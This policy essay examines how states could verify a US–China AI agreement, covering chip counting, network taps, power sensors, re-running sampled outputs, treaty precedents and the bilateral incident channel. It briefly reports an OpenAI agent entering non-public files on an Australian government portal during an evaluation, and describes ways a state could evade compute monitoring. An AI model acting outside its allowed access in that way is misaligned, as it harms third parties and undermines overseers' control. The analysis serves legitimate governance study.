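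The accounting has to be very thorough, though. Harack and colleagues ask how worried a verifier should be if a perfect system covers 80% of a country's chips. Suppose the country has a million chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The 200,000 chips outside the system could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 35 hours. To ensure that unaccounted chips could not reach it within a year, verifiers could miss only about 800. Secret chip factories would make this calculation unreliable, since nobody would know the true total.

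These figures are for training, while the example rule covers wide deployment, which is harder to hide. If millions of people use a model, foreign officials can open an account and use it too. The difficult cases are a model that a government or large company uses only internally, and a declared service that secretly passes some of its requests to an untested model.

### How much certainty is enough

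A verifier can't re-run every answer a service gives, but it can check a random sample. If a fraction *p* of the answers comes from an untested model, the chance that *n* checks will include at least one of them is

*chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n*

If 1% of answers break the rule, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. If 0.1% do, the same chance requires 3,000 checks. These numbers don't depend on the size of the service, which is why *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* expects such checks to be affordable. In its example, a fleet of 200,000 chips answers about 17 billion requests a day, so 3,000 checks would cover about one request in 5.7 million.

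But 0.1% of 17 billion is 17 million answers a day, and drafters would have to say whether that counts as wide deployment. Lowering the limit to 17,000 answers a day would take about 3 million checks. The formula also assumes that checking an answer that breaks the rules always reveals the violation.

Checks can also raise false alarms. If one honest answer in a thousand fails to match because of a hardware fault or a software bug, 3,000 daily checks will produce about three false alarms a day, or more than a thousand a year. A government that treats every alarm as a breach will soon wreck the agreement, but if it dismisses them all, a cheating state can blame its violations on faults. Before the agreement starts, the parties need to measure the normal error rate and decide what extra information the other side is entitled to see after an alarm.

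Research can supply these numbers, but it cannot determine how much doubt a government should accept. Daley calls adequate verification a political settlement, and recalls that in 1963 the United States wanted seven nuclear inspections a year while the Soviet Union offered three, figures that no scientist had derived.

### The methods and how far along they are

| Method | What it can show | State in late 2026 |
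|---|---|---|
| Satellites and intelligence | Where large sites are and roughly how big | In use |
| Inspection and chip counting | Which chips a declared site contains | Could start almost at once |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden projects and false records | Needs no new technology |
| Security features in chips | Which program ran, without exposing its data | On sale, but unproven against a major state |
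| Network taps | What data entered and left the servers | Taps exist; the analysis needs research |
| Power sensors | Whether activity fits the declaration | Experiments |
| Re-running a sample | Whether the declared model gave the declared answer | Small pilots |
| Jointly verified data centre | Whether secret data passes secret tests | A design |

A satellite can show that a country is building a large data centre, but not whether its chips are running a tested AI model, an untested one or a weather forecasting program. Spies and hackers may learn more, but a government cannot count on keeping that access, and it may be reluctant to use what it learns because an accusation could expose the source.

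**Counting chips.** Inspectors can visit a site, count its chips, look for tampering and install cameras. Between visits, a chip can help prove its own location. A trusted server sends it a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres. *Summary*, a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the chip's secret key and use it to reply from somewhere else. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using such checks now to enforce export controls against smuggling, partly to learn whether they could support a wider agreement later.

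Training and running a frontier model takes a large workforce, and any of those workers might reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple and well precedented, but say they may not work well, because much depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Fewer people will come forward if their state punishes the families of defectors.

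Some of Nvidia's AI chips already offer confidential computing, which shields a program and its data even from the machine's owner and can certify which program ran. Two parties can use it to run one side's tests on the other side's model. But Harack cautions that these features were not designed to withstand a great power. China would also have to trust an American design, and according to Harack and colleagues, no one can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. A new security feature would take years to spread because older chips would remain in use.

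Because of these problems, many designs put the monitoring in a simpler device, separate from the AI chip, that both sides can inspect. A network tap copies the data passing through a cable, computes hashes of it and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The basic equipment is mature. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 such devices to record trading traffic in Frankfurt. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a gateway that would monitor an AI cluster's traffic when neither side trusts the other's processors.

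A cheat might try to get data past the tap through radio signals or the power line. Designers don't have to stop this completely. At one kilobit per second, a one-terabyte model file would take about 250 years to leak out. The same rate would carry only about 30 word fragments of text a second, enough for perhaps one conversation but not for a mass service.

Training a model and answering users draw current in different patterns, which power sensors are meant to detect. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings from Nvidia H200 chips, including some in which training was hidden inside work declared as serving users. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists power monitoring and workload classification as deployable now, but Harack and colleagues say that classifying workloads reliably is very difficult even when nobody is hiding anything.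 Both can be right, because a sensor that is ready to install can still be easy to fool.

The strongest check on the model behind a service is to run the registered model again on a recorded question and compare the answers. However, the same model can give different answers, because computers round numbers as they add them, and adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the total. The order can depend on how many requests the chip was handling at once. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes logging that number, along with fixed details such as the software version, so that the second run can reproduce the first exactly.

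The re-running has to happen on a machine that neither side can secretly control. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties build and secure together. The developer's own servers would produce hashes of everything they did. Later, the verifier would pick some of the hashes, and the developer would bring the matching data to the neutral centre. A computer there would recompute the hashes to confirm that the data was genuine, run the verifier's secret tests on it, and release only the result. The working draft instead keeps the data in a sealed environment inside the developer's own facility. That should be easier for the developer to accept, but the verifier then has to guard equipment on its rival's territory.

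### What states could check now and in five years

Harack and colleagues plan for bad conditions. They assume that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms will rapidly increase what a given amount of computing power can do. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover this work too. They rate six kinds of agreement under these assumptions.

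| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Same |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
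| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The example rule is about computation in data centres, so it moves from "no" to "yes". This is the researchers' judgement, which no trial has confirmed, and the change depends on governments making the effort. The report suggests that separate monitoring devices might take as little as several months to design, build and deploy, but notes that many questions remain about the cost and difficulty of doing this at scale.

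Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: chip features, network taps, analog sensors (such as power meters), whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. Harack and colleagues disagree, because they consider people too unreliable to be the only means of verifying an agreement. Their doubts matter because an agreement signed now would depend mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the hardware layers until research advances.

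MIRI is more confident about starting soon. Its post summarises a 2024 report by two of its researchers on three goals: tracking chips, confirming that tracked chips are not doing large-scale training, and certifying the results of model evaluations. Where the technology doesn't exist yet, MIRI would rely on inspectors and cameras, which need no new inventions. This is probably the quickest route, but states would have to admit rivals to some of their most valuable sites. That will seem a small sacrifice to anyone who believes, as MIRI does, that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone, but not to a government that thinks the danger is modest.

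Physical access also helps least with the goal closest to the example rule. A camera can show that a chip is in its rack, but not that the developer submitted its strongest model for testing. MIRI suggests running evaluations inside protected hardware that also checks whether the tested model is the deployed one, but concedes that existing chips may not be secure enough to withstand attacks by a state.

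These three studies all come from British or American institutions, so a Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask whose interests their designs serve. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, is a joint effort by Chinese and Western researchers. It discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. The names suggest that inspections belong to the first, cryptographic proofs to the second, and monitoring equipment to the third. The paper also considers how the two countries could research these tools in a way both would trust, but it gives no timetable like Oxford's. According to the paper, the mechanisms vary in maturity, and finding acceptable arrangements will take more research, testing and contact with governments and industry.

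### Why six layers may protect less than they seem to

All these studies combine several imperfect methods. Suppose each of RAND's six layers catches half of all violations, independently of the others. The chance that a violation escapes all six is then (1/2)^6, or 1 in 64.

The result depends heavily on whether the layers fail independently. Taps and power sensors work only in data centres where somebody has installed them, so both may miss a hidden site. If its operator has also disabled reporting by the chips, all three hardware layers fail together. Similarly, whistleblowing, interviews and spying could all fail at once if the team is small and loyal.

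| Assumption | Violations that escape |
|---|---|
| All six layers are independent | 1 in 64 |
| The three hardware layers succeed or fail together | 1 in 16 |
| The three human layers also succeed or fail together | 1 in 4 |
| The layers are independent, but 10% of violations can evade them all | About 1 in 9 |

In the last row, the total is 10% plus one sixty-fourth of the remaining 90%, or 11.4%. A seventh layer would lower it only to 10.7%, so the money would be better spent on finding the weakness the layers share.

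Nobody knows the real detection rates. States could estimate them by having a trusted team stage violations, such as serving an unregistered model from a monitored site, and recording which methods detect them. If the same staged violations keep escaping several methods, those methods are not independent. Regular exercises would also reveal a system that had stopped working, whose lack of reports might otherwise be mistaken for evidence of compliance.

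### What exists and who pays for it

Harack describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic in which the parties inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. He thinks companies and government institutes could use the approach at scale today for commercial models, though not for state secrets.

The hardware is at an earlier stage. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, reports that the firm is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a single rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a testbed of H100 servers where a government-funded red team tries to defeat the monitoring. The red team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This is the builders' own account, and a single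 rack is far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips.

Exact re-running has worked on Qwen3 4B, which has about 4 billion parameters and is tiny by frontier standards. Zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a developer prove that a computation was correct without revealing the data, are slow. One system took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Proofs this slow can still be useful if they cover only a random sample of answers. By the working draft's estimates, 100 chips producing proofs all day could show with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of a service's answers broke the rule, and the same assurance for a model a hundred times larger would cost ten times as much.

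Several results that the example rule needs are still missing:

- a way to establish from recorded traffic that a cluster ran only the work its operator declared;
- tests for code and data designed to fool a re-run;
- server enclosures that reveal tampering, at a price that suits mass production;
- a plan for a neutral data centre that could protect state secrets from both sides;
- methods for AI agents that use outside tools, which Harack and colleagues call underexplored.

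The gap concerning agents is a particular problem for a cyber rule. An agent's behaviour depends on how websites and programs respond to it, and those responses may differ in a re-run.

In its account, Amodo mentions government money only for the red team. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI safety institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could fund more of the work, and that companies could volunteer to host pilots. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Amodo also says it needs companies and governments to tell it which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one kind of claim. One of its examples is the claim that the model running on certain chips has passed particular evaluations, which is very close to the example rule.

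### The case against

Daley doubts that better technology will solve the verification problem, because the difficulties reinforce one another. A state that fears spying shares less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better analysis can make this worse, since a system that is good at spotting a hidden training run is also good at uncovering secrets. The neutral data centre is meant to break this cycle by releasing only the verdict. Daley wants designers to measure what such systems leak, and regards it as conjecture that monitoring of frontier computing could detect violations without exposing secrets when a state is hostile.

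A more concrete objection is that if inspectors watch only the largest data centres, a cheat can divide the work among many small ones. Random checks are a good answer within declared sites. If a developer splits a forbidden training run into 1,000 pieces and inspectors examine 1% of all jobs, the chance that they examine at least one piece is above 99.99%, although they still have to recognise it as part of something larger. For undeclared sites, MIRI proposes tracking chips from the few factories that make them to wherever they end up. This would miss chips sold before tracking began, as well as powerful gaming chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) leaves consumer chips to further research, and assesses only whether methods are technically feasible, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems they raise.

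Algorithmic progress is a harder problem. Baker and colleagues' scheme covers only operations that use thousands of chips for months. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years, too few for the scheme to cover. States could keep lowering the threshold, but each time they would have to inspect more sites and intrude on more ordinary business. Daley accepts monitoring training compute for now, provided the agreement changes with the technology. Algorithmic progress weakens the example rule somewhat less, because serving a model to millions of people takes many chips even when training it did not.

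The optimists concede most on military systems. Once an army has loaded a model into a drone, no tap or neutral data centre can monitor it, and no army will let a rival examine its drones. Harack and colleagues expect checks on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years of work. They suggest checking models earlier, while developers are training them in data centres. They also want research into data centres built in shipping containers, which both sides could inspect and seal before an army moved them to a secret location. Neither idea would verify compliance with the understanding that the US and Chinese presidents reached in Shenzhen, since it concerns what officers do with a machine's advice.

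An agreement based on the example rule could exempt military systems and still keep untested models out of commercial products. But the parties would then have to check that a site declared as military was not serving commercial customers. This would require at least a tap on the cables leaving the site, and armed forces would resist even that.

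## Giving an international agreement the domestic law it needs

Network taps, chip counts and re-runs all need the cooperation of companies that have signed no treaty. If a company refuses to let inspectors into its data centre, they can complain only to its government, which must then make the company admit them. A government without a statute for that purpose has broken its treaty promise and has little power to correct the breach.

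Under a customary rule, written into the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot justify breaching a treaty by pointing to its own domestic law. The US Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that a treaty can bind the United States internationally without being enforceable in American courts until Congress passes a law to implement it. A government that agreed to the example rule without such a law would be responsible internationally if companies broke the rule, but could not force them to follow it.

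| Domestic power | What it does for the example rule |
|---|---|
| Demand reports | Developers disclose cyber tests and incidents |
| Enter premises | Inspectors count chips and install monitoring equipment |
| Keep registers | The state knows where the chips are and which models have passed through testing |
| Order a halt | An untested model stops serving users |
| Protect foreign secrets | Officials and contractors who leak a partner's tests or data face penalties |
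| Punish breach | Ignoring any of these duties costs more than complying |

Legislators tend to overlook the need to protect secrets that other governments share. If China gave American officials an unpublished cyber test, a freedom-of-information request or a lawsuit could expose it unless the law prevented that.

The European Union has several of these powers, since the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model, require its withdrawal and fine the provider. The US federal government has far fewer powers over models, but it can act quickly on chips. On 16 November 2026, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and servers. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and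 wrote that rule. The Treasury also leads the AI dialogue with China, so the department responsible for the incident channel has shown that it can get binding rules imposed on companies.

### National accounts for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting civilian nuclear material to make them. Its standard safeguards agreement, dating from the early 1970s, requires each of these countries to run its own system of accounting for this material. Facility operators measure what they hold and report it to a national authority, which reports to the IAEA.

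The accounts divide the country's nuclear plants into areas and strike a balance for each:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 110 kg. It should have 510 kg left, but measures 507 kg. If the error in the whole calculation is typically about 2 kg, the missing 3 kg could easily be measurement error, but a gap of 8 kg, the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb, would need an explanation.

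The IAEA takes its figures and list of sites from the national system but draws its own conclusions. Its inspectors compare the plant's records with the state's reports, take their own measurements, send samples to the agency's laboratories and use seals and cameras to watch material between visits. They can also compare one country's record of an export with another's record of the import. The agreement requires the IAEA to make full use of the national system and avoid duplicating its work, so a country with good accounts can expect fewer intrusions. An additional protocol, which many countries have accepted since 1997, gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared activities.

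This kind of accounting works better for chips than for plutonium, because inspectors can count chips exactly. If a company registers 100,000 chips, buys 20,000 and scraps 5,000, inspectors should find 115,000. If they find 114,200, then 800 are missing, which is roughly enough to reach the EU's compute threshold in a year on the assumptions used earlier. Inspectors could check the purchases against the chip maker's sales records. The same method doesn't work for models, because a developer can copy one and still have the original. A register of tested models can therefore show what a developer has declared, but inspectors can't use it to detect an unrecorded copy.

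The safeguards agreement also sets out when an incident is serious enough to report, which the US–China channel has left open. A country must send the IAEA a special report "without delay" if an unusual incident suggests a loss of nuclear material above a limit that the country and the agency have agreed in advance, so officials don't have to debate what counts as serious during the incident.

As nuclear-weapon states, however, the United States and China accept IAEA safeguards only at facilities they choose to offer. Neither has opened its whole nuclear industry to the kind of accounting that an AI agreement would require of both.

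### National authorities for chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent because it places the same duties on both countries. Each party must make the treaty's prohibitions part of its criminal law, apply them to its citizens abroad, and set up a national authority to work with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections.

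Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments collect declarations from private firms that handle certain chemicals above fixed thresholds. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes but is also an ingredient of mustard gas. A firm must declare any plant that makes, processes or consumes more than one tonne of it a year, and a plant that handles more than ten tonnes a year is open to routine inspection. OPCW inspectors check whether the plant's activities match its declaration and whether it is making any of the most dangerous chemicals. A party can also request a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory, declared or not, although no party did so in the convention's first 25 years.

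During a challenge inspection, the host may cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to rooms they pick at random. This is called managed access, and a data centre could use much the same methods. The host must still convince the inspectors in some other way that whatever it hides is unrelated to the treaty.

After a country ratifies a treaty, its legislature can still delay implementation or weaken the inspection rights that negotiators won, as happened with the convention in the United States. The country joined in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998, and companies did not have to file their first declarations until 2000. The law lets officials seek a warrant when an owner refuses entry, which inspectors need because the US Constitution protects private premises from unreasonable searches. But it also lets the president refuse a challenge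 inspection on national security grounds, a veto the convention does not contain, and it bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad.

A treaty on the example rule could borrow from both systems. National authorities would register chips and tested models, and send summaries to the other side. Foreign inspectors would choose some entries at random, do their own count of the chips and check model fingerprints with equipment they trust. The treaty should set out the main clauses of the implementing law and take effect only when both legislatures have passed them.

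### The US–China incident channel

The agreement reached in September 2026 is much more modest. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, in talks that excluded chip export controls. The two governments announced a deal within a week.

The White House fact sheet, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), describes a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, describes the same dialogue and channel. The most visible difference between the accounts is that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and reports that both leaders agreed to use the term, while China's announcement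 calls it artificial intelligence. This difference would be harmless in a dialogue, but a treaty would need one defined term, or each side could claim that a particular system fell outside the agreement.

Neither account mentions a duty to notify or a promise to pass any domestic law. The two governments also disagree about where such promises might lead. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

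Trade officials are in charge of the US-China AI dialogue. According to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng set it up under the two countries' trade consultations and had already held a first session. This gives the dialogue senior sponsors who talk regularly, but also ties it to an unstable relationship. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* notes that the trade truce faces a deadline in January.

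Bessent gave a fuller account on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and warned that the countries' interests would not always coincide. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident with its own models.

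He did not define a serious incident, and others have suggested different tests. Stan reports that the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that amount to national security threats. In interviews with VOA, Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge expects unauthorised access by an autonomous agent to be a likely trigger, while Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Whether a case like the breach of the Australian health data portal counts as a serious incident would depend on the test chosen.

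| Possible trigger | Would a breach like the Australian one count? |
|---|---|
| Threat to national security | Probably not |
| Serious incident involving the notifying country's models | Depends on "serious" |
| Unauthorised access by an autonomous agent | Yes |
| Serious physical or economic harm | No, on what is publicly known |

Triolo's trigger is the best starting point because technicians can often confirm unauthorised access within hours, while the harm may take months to emerge. But it would produce many trivial alerts if agents often enter restricted systems. The governments could report those in a monthly summary and save immediate alerts for incidents involving hospitals, power grids and similar systems.

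Staffing is another gap. Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing safety institutes. An engineer who receives an alert needs a counterpart who can answer questions about server logs. The two countries' delegations were poorly matched when they met in Geneva in May 2024, because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

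The governments have not explained what should follow an alert either. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. At a minimum, the sender should be ready to identify the model, the affected addresses and the time of first contact, and to confirm whether it has stopped the agent. The receiver should acknowledge the message and preserve its own logs. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that if the incident involves nuclear command systems, communication should quickly reach the two leaders.

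### What November produced

The Shenzhen summit on 19 November did not fill these gaps. President Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times reported a pledge of greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

It is less clear whether the separate dialogue session took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gave 27 November as the confirmed date and described several rounds of preparation on the agenda and participants. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri published three days before that date, described the session as upcoming. No other outlet is known to have confirmed the date, and neither government is known to have published a result.

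Abiri proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. The example rule covers the same subject, and Bessent had already included pre-release testing on his own list. But discussing testing would not give either government the power to require it.

### Eighty-four days

On 18 June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government portal. OpenAI has reported no evidence that the agent accessed records tied to individual patients, according to EconoTimes. The company learned of the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

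If OpenAI found out on 1 August, it did so after 44 days and told Australia 40 days later. If it found out on 31 August, the figures are 74 and 10. Either way, more than half of the delay came before the company knew, and a reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that part.

The main reporting deadlines all start when a company learns of an incident or its model's role in it. California's SB 53 allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice counts from when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, or two if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. The New York governor's office has described the RAISE Act's 72 hours as starting when the developer determines that an incident has occurred,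 which could be later than the first warning sign.

The next table assumes that the breach qualified under each rule and that OpenAI understood the breach on the day it learned of it.

| Rule | Time allowed | Deadline if OpenAI learned on 1 August | Deadline if it learned on 31 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act, had it been in force | 72 hours | 4 August | 3 September |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 6 August | 5 September |
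| California SB 53 | 15 days | 16 August | 15 September |

A report on 10 September would have missed the New York and EU deadlines whichever day in August OpenAI learned of the breach. It would have met California's deadline only if that day was 26 August or later.

But the breach probably did not qualify in California, because even the clause on models that deceive their developers applies only when the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's amended law follows California's closely. The EU code is more likely to apply, though OpenAI could argue that the breach was not serious, that the harm fell outside the EU, or that the model was not yet on the European market.

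More importantly, none of these rules would have required anyone to tell Australia, the country whose portal had been entered. Reports under the EU code can also go to national authorities, and California may pass the reports it receives to the federal government, but a company could meet every deadline in the table without Australia being told.

An agreement could close that gap with a second deadline. If developers had been required to tell their own government within 72 hours, and that government to tell the affected one within another 24, Australia would have heard between 5 August and 4 September. That is 6 to 36 days sooner than it did, but still at least 48 days after the breach. Earlier notice would require the monitoring duty in the example rule to cover training as well as tests, and the 72 hours to start when a reasonably careful company would have noticed the breach. Companies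 should also be free to warn the victim directly, as OpenAI eventually did, because going through a government adds delay.

### Whether reporting at home has to come first

The portal case supports Triolo's view that mandatory reporting at home has to come before a threshold for notifying the other country. China already has part of such a system. Since November 2025, its cybersecurity rules have given operators of critical infrastructure as little as one hour to report serious incidents. But the rules are designed for damage to an operator's own network, so they fit less well when an agent causes trouble on somebody else's.

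There is a case for opening the channel without waiting for Congress, which could take years to act. Governments learn of some incidents from victims and intelligence agencies. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can currently support, but he still sees value in dialogue as a confidence-building measure.

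Triolo is right that mandatory reporting makes the channel reliable, but the reporting laws may not need to come first. Without them, a government can still pass on a warning when it happens to have one, but the other side can't infer anything from a month without warnings. With mandatory reporting and penalties for hiding incidents, such a month is weak evidence that nothing serious has happened. The two governments could open the channel now and set a date by which each must have a reporting law. They should also agree on how to protect the information they receive, since Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on this.

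### Promises that domestic law may not support

A treaty partner cannot rely on a company's voluntary commitments, including those in the White House Accord, because the company can change its mind without breaking any law. In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the precise deadlines are in the voluntary code. A foreign government could therefore count on a provider that had not signed the code to report an incident, but not to do so within five days.

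American state laws on AI are binding, but the federal government may displace them. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge these laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but a court ruling or an act of Congress could stop one from applying. A Chinese negotiator would be unwise to accept California's SB 53 as proof that the United States can deliver incident reports, since the federal government that signed the agreement might also be trying to overturn the law that requires them. The Constitution also forbids California from making its own treaty.

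A federal reporting law would be the straightforward remedy. SB 53 already lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own. Until Congress acts, a federal promise to leave state reporting laws alone would at least preserve the reporting they require. Even that promise is uncertain, because President Trump has reportedly made conflicting statements about regulation. In Shenzhen he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA, but Mint cites a Fox News report in which he said that both he and Xi want regulations.

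Military and intelligence exemptions are harder to remedy. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and any US–China agreement would almost certainly contain a similar exemption. That exemption would keep some of the accidents that a rival is most likely to mistake for an attack out of an incident channel. Intelligence agencies also break into foreign networks on purpose and will not report it. A government caught doing so could use the channel to claim that a company's AI agent had escaped from a test. The other side could check that claim only against the company's records, which is another reason for domestic law to require companies to keep them and let a regulator disclose them.

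The exemption should cover only a particular classified deployment of a model. Developers sell the same models to armies and to the public, so exempting every model with a military customer could remove most leading models from the agreement. The developer would still have to test the commercial version, register it and report what its agents do on other people's networks.

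## What international agreements give back to research and domestic law

A government that passes the laws a treaty needs must put in political effort and deal with complaints from its own companies early on. In return, an agreement can give it confidence that rivals face the same limits, definitions that several countries share, and support for the research that makes the rules workable.

### When a verified limit beats racing

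The competition argument against AI rules is that a country that limits its developers gives the lead to a country that doesn't. A simple model with two states shows when this is right. Each state chooses whether to limit its developers or let them race, and gets a score for the outcome, where a higher score is better.

| | State B limits | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| State A limits | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
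| State A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B limits its developers, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by limiting its own. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by limiting. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both limited their developers. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An unverified promise to limit developers doesn't help, because each side still gets more by breaking it.

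Now suppose that inspectors catch a cheating state with probability *q*, early enough for the other state to drop its own limits and catch up. Both then end up with 1. On average, cheating is worth 4 × (1 − q) + 1 × q, or 4 − 3q, while keeping the agreement is worth 3. Cheating stops paying once q is above one third. If T is the payoff from racing alone, R the payoff when both limit and P the payoff when both race, the general condition is

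*q > (T − R) / (T − P)*

The detection rate q must exceed only one third when racing alone is worth 4, but it must exceed 7/9, or 78%, when racing alone is worth 10. In the earlier example, six verification layers failed in two groups, and one violation in four escaped. That 75% detection rate would be ample in the first case and slightly too low in the second.

Verification also makes it safer to trust a rival. A state that is certain its rival will cheat should race, however good the inspectors are. If q is 50%, limiting is the better choice when the rival is more likely than not to comply. If q is 80%, any chance of compliance above one in eight is enough.

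These payoffs are invented, and the real ones depend on how dangerous each government thinks AI is. For a government that sees little danger, R may be lower than P, and then even perfect inspections wouldn't persuade it to sign. A government that expects a race to end in disaster even for the winner would put T below R. It would hold back if its rival did, and would need inspections only to check whether its rival was holding back.

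### Washington, Anthropic and Beijing

President Trump has given two kinds of reason for resisting limits on AI. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reported that in September he worried about giving up America's edge over China and thought that winning would help with the risks. He also said that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen", and the next day he called the warnings a hoax, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Verified limits on China would address his worry about losing the lead, but not his dismissal of the risks.

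In a dispute covered by Fortune (2026), David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that an AI regulator would handicap the United States because China "will not adopt the same constraints". A treaty binding both countries could remove that objection, but it would not address his other complaint, that models would wait in long queues for approval.

America's lead makes the problem harder because a government that expects to win a race values racing at more than 1. If the United States valued racing at 3.5, it would reject an agreement worth 3 even if inspectors could catch every violation.

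Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a way to slow down while keeping that lead. He doesn't want companies to stop training models. He wants them to take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
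- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Competition law may forbid rivals from making such agreements, so they would need government support.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei says any slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He backs restrictions on selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them, and stronger protection against model theft.

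China's foreign ministry responded by warning that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" could disrupt efforts to govern AI, according to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which accused Amodei of trying to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". But President Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks when he met Trump in November, so China seems to object to limits that would keep it behind, not to cooperation.

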